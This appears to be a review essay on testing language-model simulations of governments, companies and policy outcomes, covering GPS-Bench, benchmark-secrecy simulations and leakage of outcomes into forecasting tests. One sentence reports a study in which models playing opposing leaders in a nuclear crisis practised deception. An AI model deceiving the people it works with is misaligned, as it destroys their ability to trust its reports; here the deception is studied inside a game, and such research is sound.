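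The lack of variety is less serious than it seems, because the human sample contains hundreds of different people, while each model's sample is more like one person playing 60 times. A fairer comparison would have the same person play repeatedly, or pool several models. Pham and colleagues ran the full comprehension audit on Qwen, which isn't one of the seven models they compared with people. Those seven may understand the race much better, but we can't tell from Qwen's results.

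The models' play depended heavily on their instructions, which gave each company's executive one of six levels of appetite for risk. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, scores on a paid test of risk appetite before the game had almost no correlation with how they played. Someone who writes "a risk-tolerant government" in a prompt may therefore have already decided much of the result.

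A simulated actor can also respond to incentives more sensibly than real people do. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas the experiment with people found no clear difference in behaviour between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Opus may suit a model of a rational company, but anyone simulating a real one should check whether real companies respond to risk so strongly.

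### Language models as governments

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with student groups in four simulated crises involving the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group represented a government, a company or another organisation. In each round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

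In the first round, which had 63 decisions, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which had 45, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from the menus of actions would give 17–33% agreement, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round. Two groups of students wouldn't always agree either, so even a perfect imitation of students in general would score below 100%.

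Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a situation grows more complex. A simpler explanation is that the students learned and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas the published prompt asks the model for both rounds in a single answer. The prompt also has one model decide for all the governments. Because that model has access to every side's plans, no government in the simulation can surprise or deceive another. The simulation therefore fails the requirement about information, however closely its actors resemble real governments in other ways.

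The models' explanations were mostly about stability, cooperation and lower risk, with little adversarial reasoning. But all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students tended to do. Testers should therefore judge an actor's aims by its actions as well as its explanations.

Solopova and colleagues warn that this cooperative slant may keep models from representing the full range of geopolitical thinking. That worry is reasonable for this set-up but may not apply to every set-up. They also cite a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne in which models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and practised deception. A better test would give each government its own model and private information.

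### A simulated market for AI tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how AI companies respond to the benchmarks that measure their products. Language models play six companies, a regulator and four types of funder over 40 monthly rounds, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media. When benchmark makers kept their questions secret, scores moved closer to user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. They moved further from it on the other three, because the secret questions gave more credit for skills in which the companies were already strong.

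They checked the simulation against six threats to validity, taken from earlier work by Zhou and colleagues:

| Threat | Question for the tester | What Dave and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Do the actors differ from one another? | Gave each company its own character and strengths |
| Interaction | Do they influence one another through sensible channels? | Limited them to public scores, news and announcements |
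| Memory | Do they remember what they decided? | Showed them their own notes from recent months |
| Minimal control | Do the instructions push them towards a result? | Kept words such as "gaming" out of the prompts |
| Unawareness | Can they guess what the study is testing? | Used fictional names and never mentioned the hypothesis |
| Realism | Does their world rest on evidence? | Took some settings from data and chose others by judgement |

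The precautions are sensible but imperfect. One fictional company is a public benefit corporation that pursues human-level AI and wants everyone to share the benefits. Most readers would think of OpenAI, and a language model may well make the same association.

The finding about secrecy held when the researchers changed the actors. When they replaced the language models with simple rules, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The general pattern also held when they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, although they ran those two models only three times per condition.

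The finding is weak evidence that the actors are realistic, because it barely depends on them. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the effect came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The actors' decisions were much less stable. In one run, the researchers announced that a rival had released a cheap and powerful open model, and four of the five other companies raised research's share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points. In three reruns, the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. The companies discussed the news every time, so a reader of a single transcript could easily have mistaken one run's response for a general one.

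Luck also had a large effect on who won, so a single run of a simulation like this is only anecdotal evidence. Across 50 runs, one company's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, depending largely on when it had its first critical safety incident.

### A source of hypotheses

Few simulations are tested this thoroughly. Larooij and Törnberg's review, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that 15 of 35 simulations were checked only for plausibility. Larooij and Törnberg also argue, according to Dave and colleagues, that language models make validation harder because their workings are opaque, they carry cultural biases and their answers vary at random. People can also reject a good forecast because it seems implausible. Green describes how managers at a New Zealand electricity company role-played their competitors, then ignored the result because it clashed with their own beliefs, although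 it turned out to be right.

The best argument for simulations with language models is that they can suggest hypotheses worth testing even if they aren't realistic. Nobody can observe companies' true capabilities in the real market or rerun a year with secret benchmarks, but Dave and colleagues could do both in their simulation for a dollar or two a run. Their simulation suggested that secrecy backfires when hidden questions reward skills companies have already built up, and others can now test this on real leaderboards. Dave and colleagues say that the simulation itself "predicts no real market".

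Such simulations are a good way to generate ideas, as long as someone tests the ideas. The simulated actors' behavior still matters because it affects which ideas come up. If the actors rarely think adversarially, the simulation will produce few hypotheses about deception, and a government that relied on it might not notice the gap.

Anyone who wants to use language-model actors for more than this should run at least five tests:

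1. Ask the actor to recall the rules, then to work out the current state and the result of a possible move. Use the same model and wording as in the simulation.
2. Check that its aims are stable. Reword the brief, rename the options and change their order, then compare whole runs. Someone who hasn't seen the brief should be able to infer the aims from the actor's moves.
3. Change one incentive, such as the penalty for breaking a treaty, and check that the actor responds sensibly. If the real institution is known to respond weakly, count a very strong response as a fault.
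4. Repeat the simulation from the same starting point and report the spread of results. Compare it with the spread among people who play the same role, since too little variety gives false confidence and too much may be noise.
5. Swap the underlying model and keep everything else the same. If the result changes, it depends on the choice of model. If it doesn't, try simple rules as well, to find out whether the actors affect the result at all.

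An actor that passes all five probably understands the exercise and pursues consistent aims, but it may still behave unlike the government it represents. To check, testers have to compare its choices with the real government's, as GPS-Bench does using policy decisions on the public record.

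## Testing a policy simulator on the public record

GPS-Bench, released in September 2026, compares simulated policymaking with documented outcomes. For each AI policy, a simulator has to predict whether it will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each party will gain or lose. Le and colleagues check these predictions against votes, company filings, lobbying disclosures and other public records.

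### The export controls of October 2022

The running example is a US rule of 7 October 2022 that barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. The rule affected many parties not named in its text, including chip foundries, toolmakers in allied countries and Chinese AI labs.

First, a curator confirms the policy's official text, date and legal status, and the pipeline adds dated events that preceded it. The pipeline then builds each simulated actor from what the real one had done before the policy, so the simulated chipmakers start from a record of real lobbying rather than a one-line description of a profit-seeking company.

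A language model then predicts what happens next. It can make one joint prediction for the whole policy and every actor, or run as separate agents that each play one actor, with or without exchanging messages.

In a run with ten separate agents, the agents playing the US executive and Congress wanted to expand the controls and expected to benefit from them. The chipmakers wanted looser limits and expected the controls to hurt them. China's government expected to benefit because the controls would justify its drive for self-reliance. The agents then lobbied one another for ten rounds and sent 270 messages, none of which changed any agent's position.

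This run shows how the method works, but it can't show foresight, because the models playing the actors were trained on text written up to about 2024. In another exchange on the same rule, the agent for the US executive proposes extending the controls to the A800 and H800, chips that NVIDIA made for China to comply with the October rule and announced only afterwards. An agent limited to evidence from before 7 October should not have been able to name them.

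### The corpus, and the parts of the chain without a score

The corpus holds 1,233 laws, bills, regulations and other policy instruments. Human annotators coded 679 cases from cited evidence, recording who acted, what they did and how the policy affected them. Le and colleagues call these labels Gold. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, called Silver, which serve mainly as training data. Policies from before 2024 are used for training and those from 2024 onwards for testing.

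A simulation also produces the actors' actions, the mechanisms through which those actions work (such as higher costs or lost access), and wider changes in the economy or world politics. The main results don't measure the accuracy of any of these, so a simulator that correctly predicts harm to chipmakers for the wrong reason still gets full credit.

An appendix does test the actions, on 2,466 pairs of a policy and an actor. Annotators had verified that the actor took no public action in about half of these pairs. The test uses F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of real cases the model found. A perfect score is 1. Given a record of each actor's past actions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.24, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". The model recognised only 1% of the cases in which the actor took no public action. This is a serious fault in a policy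 simulator, because many organisations respond to a new rule by staying quiet.

### Passage: a hard baseline to beat

Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, 14 have become law. Someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 97% of the time, so Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the forecaster's accuracy on adopted policies and their accuracy on failed ones. Always predicting failure scores 0.5 by this measure.

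| What the forecaster sees | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The jurisdiction and nothing else | 0.86 |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
| The bill and a multi-agent simulation | 0.96 (contaminated) |
| The title only, on 329 US bills | 0.51–0.55 |

A rule based only on where a policy comes from predicts adoption better than a language model given information about the policy itself. Federal bills in the United States nearly always fail, while the corpus presumably includes many policies from other countries because they were adopted. When the model is also given earlier events, it scores three points higher than the rule. If that gain holds up, it is real but small. A fairer test would compare bills within a single jurisdiction.

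The title-only test comes close to that, and the models did little better than guessing on it. Le and colleagues call it the leak-free version because the summaries in their dataset reveal the outcome of most US bills, even with words such as "vetoed" removed. The forecasts that scored 0.80 and 0.89 seem to have used these summaries, so both figures may be too high. A title also contains much less legitimate information than a summary, so we can't attribute the whole drop to leakage.

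The multi-agent score of 0.96 is the least informative, although it is the most likely to impress a reader. Le and colleagues consider it contaminated by knowledge of the outcomes and keep it only as an upper bound.

### Who gains and who loses

The score for direction of impact is the average of the F1 scores for benefits and harms. Always giving the more common answer scores 0.39.

| Method, without training | Score |
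|---|---|
| One joint prediction | 0.77 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see the others' answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that communicate for three rounds | 0.70 |

The joint prediction probably does better because gains and losses are often relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may help their regulators and users, and an agent that thinks only about its own position can miss this. Letting agents communicate closes some of the gap here, but in a separate test on 20 bills, agents that communicated never did better than agents that stayed silent. The reason to simulate actors separately is that their messages show who might lobby or join forces with whom, which a joint prediction can't show.

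The score of 0.77 also covers only part of the task, because the model receives a list of the actors that the policy affected. An official who wants to know whom a new bill will hurt would not have that list. When the model had to pick out the affected actors from 34 roles, the joint prediction had an F1 of 0.39 and the separate agents 0.28. About 14% of the roles are affected, so answering "affected" every time would score 2 × 0.14 / 1.14, or about 0.25. The separate agents hardly beat that, since each tends to answer that the policy affects its own role.

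Richer descriptions of the actors raised the score of separate agents from 0.64 to 0.70 with GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45 with DeepSeek-V3. Adding documented examples of how earlier policies had affected similar actors brought all the models tested to 0.70 or more.

The results from fine-tuning (further training on examples) come from different tests. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.604 before training, 0.630 after training on Silver labels, 0.673 on Gold and 0.716 on both. These four scores are comparable because they use the same human labels. The study's highest score, 0.85, is not comparable with them or with the joint prediction's 0.77, because it comes from a larger set of cases with 12 broad roles instead of 34, and the test labels are partly Silver. A model trained on one annotator's labels can score well on other labels from that annotator partly by learning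 the annotator's habits.

On that larger set, the small trained model clearly outperformed the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 0.67. But nobody has shown that the small model would also do better on human labels alone.

### The right companies in the wrong arrangement

One simulated policy was the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power. NVIDIA's agent proposed working with Microsoft to supply the programme. Microsoft's agent, which had not seen this proposal, proposed working with NVIDIA to do the same. In reality, NVIDIA committed $30 million, most of it as cloud computing, and Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits.

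The simulation named two real participants and roughly what they would contribute, but the two had no deal with each other. They were among six companies that made parallel commitments to a programme organised by the federal government. Le and colleagues warn against treating the match as a validated prediction. An official who relied on the simulation might try to broker a partnership between two companies, when the real programme needed a public body to invite many. The simulated partnership would also have ended if Microsoft had pulled out, whereas the real programme would have kept five of its six contributors.

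The match is also hard to judge because NVIDIA and Microsoft were among the partners the agents approached most often in their 74 proposals across 15 policies. An agent that always suggested the best-known chip company or cloud provider might have got this one right too. A fair test would check all seven pairs of agents that chose each other against the record, then compare the results with that simple rule.

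The model may also have reproduced the answer from its pretraining data. The pilot began in January 2024, and Qwen2.5, the model family used for fine-tuning, came out that September. Leaving the pilot out of the fine-tuning examples doesn't remove it from the pretraining data.

### How the outcome gets in

The most obvious way for outcomes to leak into a test is through what the model memorised in training. The main predictor in GPS-Bench is a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data officially end in September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. A small Qwen model answered only one correctly, but it reproduced many later events when tested in another way. Six questions are very few, and some correct answers could be guesses, but the result is enough reason not to trust an official cut-off.

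*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cut-off dates to tell users when answers may be out of date. In its example, a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, but gave the right date when the prompt listed its cut-off as November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include.

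In *WorldReasoner* (2026), one model's accuracy without web search fell from 69.2% to 52.7% when questions that had opened before its cut-off were removed.

Even a partial memory can distort a score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show with a simple model. Let *P* be the forecast the model would honestly make and *Y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Memory pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

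leaked forecast = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wY*

Suppose a simulator's forecast gives weight *w* to its memory of the outcome and 1 − *w* to the forecast it would have made without that memory. The memory then multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². If the forecast without memory was 20% for a law that passed, a *w* of 0.5 raises it to 60% and lowers the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.16, which is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer.

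Web search can also leak later information, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled questions and searched Google for pages dated before each one opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. One database of missile tests was dated 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. On questions whose answers had leaked, a model had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with leaky ones.

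Search engines also use present knowledge to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently.

The choice of questions can give away answers too. Suppose a test from 2025 includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the testers could only know the answer in 2025 if it was no.

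Bills have the same problem because success is recorded sooner than failure. A bill counts as adopted on the day it becomes law, but usually counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns, up to two years after the bill was introduced. Suppose members introduce 100 AI bills in January 2025, and ten will eventually pass. By mid-2026, eight have passed, two have been vetoed and 90 are pending. In a test that uses only the settled bills, a simulator that always predicts success would be right 80% of the time, compared with 10% across all 100 bills.

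Le and colleagues could find only three failed policies recent enough to rule out memorization, so they left a fully controlled test of passage predictions out of their main results. The three were a vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Date filter on web search | Updated pages, sidebars, present-day rankings | Almost none |
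| A language model that screens out later pages | Whatever the screen misses | Loses some legitimate evidence |
| Frozen archive of old pages | The forecasting model's memory | A narrow range of sources |
| Search results saved while a question is open | Memory, if the model is newer than the question | Waiting, and no new searches later |
| Model trained only on early text | Misdated training text | Small, weak models |
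| Names removed or facts changed | Recognisable circumstances | Lost information, or no known right answer |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Nothing about the outcome | Waiting, and few outcomes |

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to screen out pages that contain later information. This keeps testing fast, but Paleka and colleagues identify a bias that remains even if the screen catches every leak. A page that now reports the outcome may originally have suggested a different one. When the screen removes that page, the forecaster doesn't see evidence that would have misled them at the time.

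An archive that nobody can edit does not need to be screened. *Hindcast* (2026) uses monthly snapshots of Reddit, which capture early public reactions to events. These snapshots would probably be a poor substitute for the filings and lobbying records that a policy simulator needs.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. They later repeated some of the searches, with date filters, for 60 questions that had since settled. One service's later results made the answer nearly explicit for 92% of these questions. A model given those results had a Brier score of 0.08 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 when given the saved results.

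Using the saved evidence, every model tested did worse than the market price. If a simulator appears to beat a well-informed market by a wide margin, its testers should therefore suspect a leak. Changing the search service also changed one model's score by more than the gap between the best and worst of the four main models. GPS-Bench is therefore right to give its joint and separate agents the same evidence, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure which agents had better search results.

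Training a model only on text written before the events being tested is a direct way to keep it from remembering the outcomes. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained only on text up to that year. They have 1.3 billion parameters, against 72 billion for the larger Qwen model in GPS-Bench, so they would struggle to simulate a finance ministry. Dating the text is also difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google".

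These small models are more useful as controls. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Models that could not have known the answer scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, because their general assumptions about different periods happened to help. Six of seven modern models beat a control of this kind, which is much better evidence of memory than beating chance. The same caution applies to bills, because a model that assumes Congress rarely passes them will look well informed without remembering any votes.

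A common check is to compare a model's scores before and after its training cut-off and attribute any drop to leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that were settled after the models' cut-offs, so no answers could have leaked. The check still flagged four of the five, because models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended. One better test is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cut-off. Another is to compare the model with a clean control over the same dates, but the control must gain as much from recent knowledge as the model does. A very weak control gains less, which makes the leakage look larger than it is.

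Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which models given this instruction remained 52% away from true ignorance.

Testers can also change the facts so that remembering the real outcome no longer helps. In an earlier system by Le and colleagues, a model put the chance of adopting a frontier-AI licensing bill at 82% in a scenario set a week after a catastrophic AI attack. The real bill was vetoed, so the model wasn't simply repeating history, but nobody can say whether 82% was right.

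### Forecasts made before the answer exists

Only registering a forecast in advance fully prevents knowledge of the outcome from influencing it. GPS-Bench has 68 such forecasts on pending measures, and Le and colleagues will score them after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

This will be the cleanest test of the simulator so far, but probably not a very informative one. If the 68 measures are ordinary federal AI bills and pass at the past rate of 14 in 558, the expected number that become law is between one and two. If their outcomes are also independent, there is about an 18% chance that none will pass, which would leave balanced accuracy undefined. If exactly one passes and the simulator is right about all the failures, its balanced accuracy will be either 0.5 or 1, depending on whether it predicted that bill would pass.

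The test will also provide little evidence on predictions of who gains and who loses, because a bill that fails never takes effect. To test those predictions, the team would need to register forecasts about rules that are nearly certain to come into force, such as final regulations, and then wait for their effects. Those forecasts could also cover actions and mechanisms, which would begin to fill the gap in what GPS-Bench scores.

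### Correcting a simulator on early outcomes

Once some outcomes are known, the makers of a simulator should use them to improve it, but those outcomes can then no longer serve as a test.

Suppose a simulator gives each of ten early bills a 60% chance of passing, and two pass. Its makers conclude that it is too optimistic and lower its 60% forecasts to 20%. Ten more bills follow in the next session, and five pass.

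| Forecast for every bill | Brier score, early bills (2 of 10 pass) | Brier score, later bills (5 of 10 pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 60% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Corrected, 20% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The correction halves the error on the early bills, but it was bound to reduce that error because the makers chose it to fit those bills. It makes the forecasts for the later bills worse. Only the later bills can be used to test whether the makers had found a lasting fault in the simulator or had adjusted it to one unusual session.

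Businesses already correct simulators in this way, with far more data than governments have. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) reports that language-model agents correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of 67 marketing experiments at an online retailer. Always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction only 69% of the time.

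The predicted effects were also much too large. Hut and Masoero used customers' behaviour from before each experiment to fit a correction, which they applied to the experiment. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. Much of the gain probably came from shrinking exaggerated effects, and shrinking them doesn't show that the agents can tell a good advertisement from a bad one.

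Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, corrected forecasts of deliveries to a retailer's warehouses. Starting after four weeks of real data, they refitted the correction each week on all the data so far and applied it only to later weeks. The largest improvement reduced the average error from 9.4% to 6.9%, and some forecasts hardly improved. The first corrections to a government simulator that gets a few clear outcomes a year would probably help less.

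With the outcomes in date order, a model updated on each event in turn still learns to predict only a short way ahead, as Paleka and colleagues note. If the makers correct a simulator with outcomes up to June, its forecast for July tests one month of foresight, even if the simulated story began in January. Any baseline should receive the same information up to June. Bills from one session also share causes, so a correction that works later in that session may still fail in the next.

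A simulator's makers can bias its test score without training on the test set. If they try twenty versions of a prompt on the same later bills and publish the best score, that score will be too high, because the best version was partly lucky. GPS-Bench already reports results for many combinations of models, prompts and forms of communication on policies from 2024 onwards. Makers therefore need to choose a single version and run it on another set of outcomes that nobody has looked at.

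The 68 pending forecasts can serve as the test set only once. If Le and colleagues used the results to correct the simulator after January, they would have to test the corrected version on bills from the next Congress, most of which won't count as failed until January 2029.
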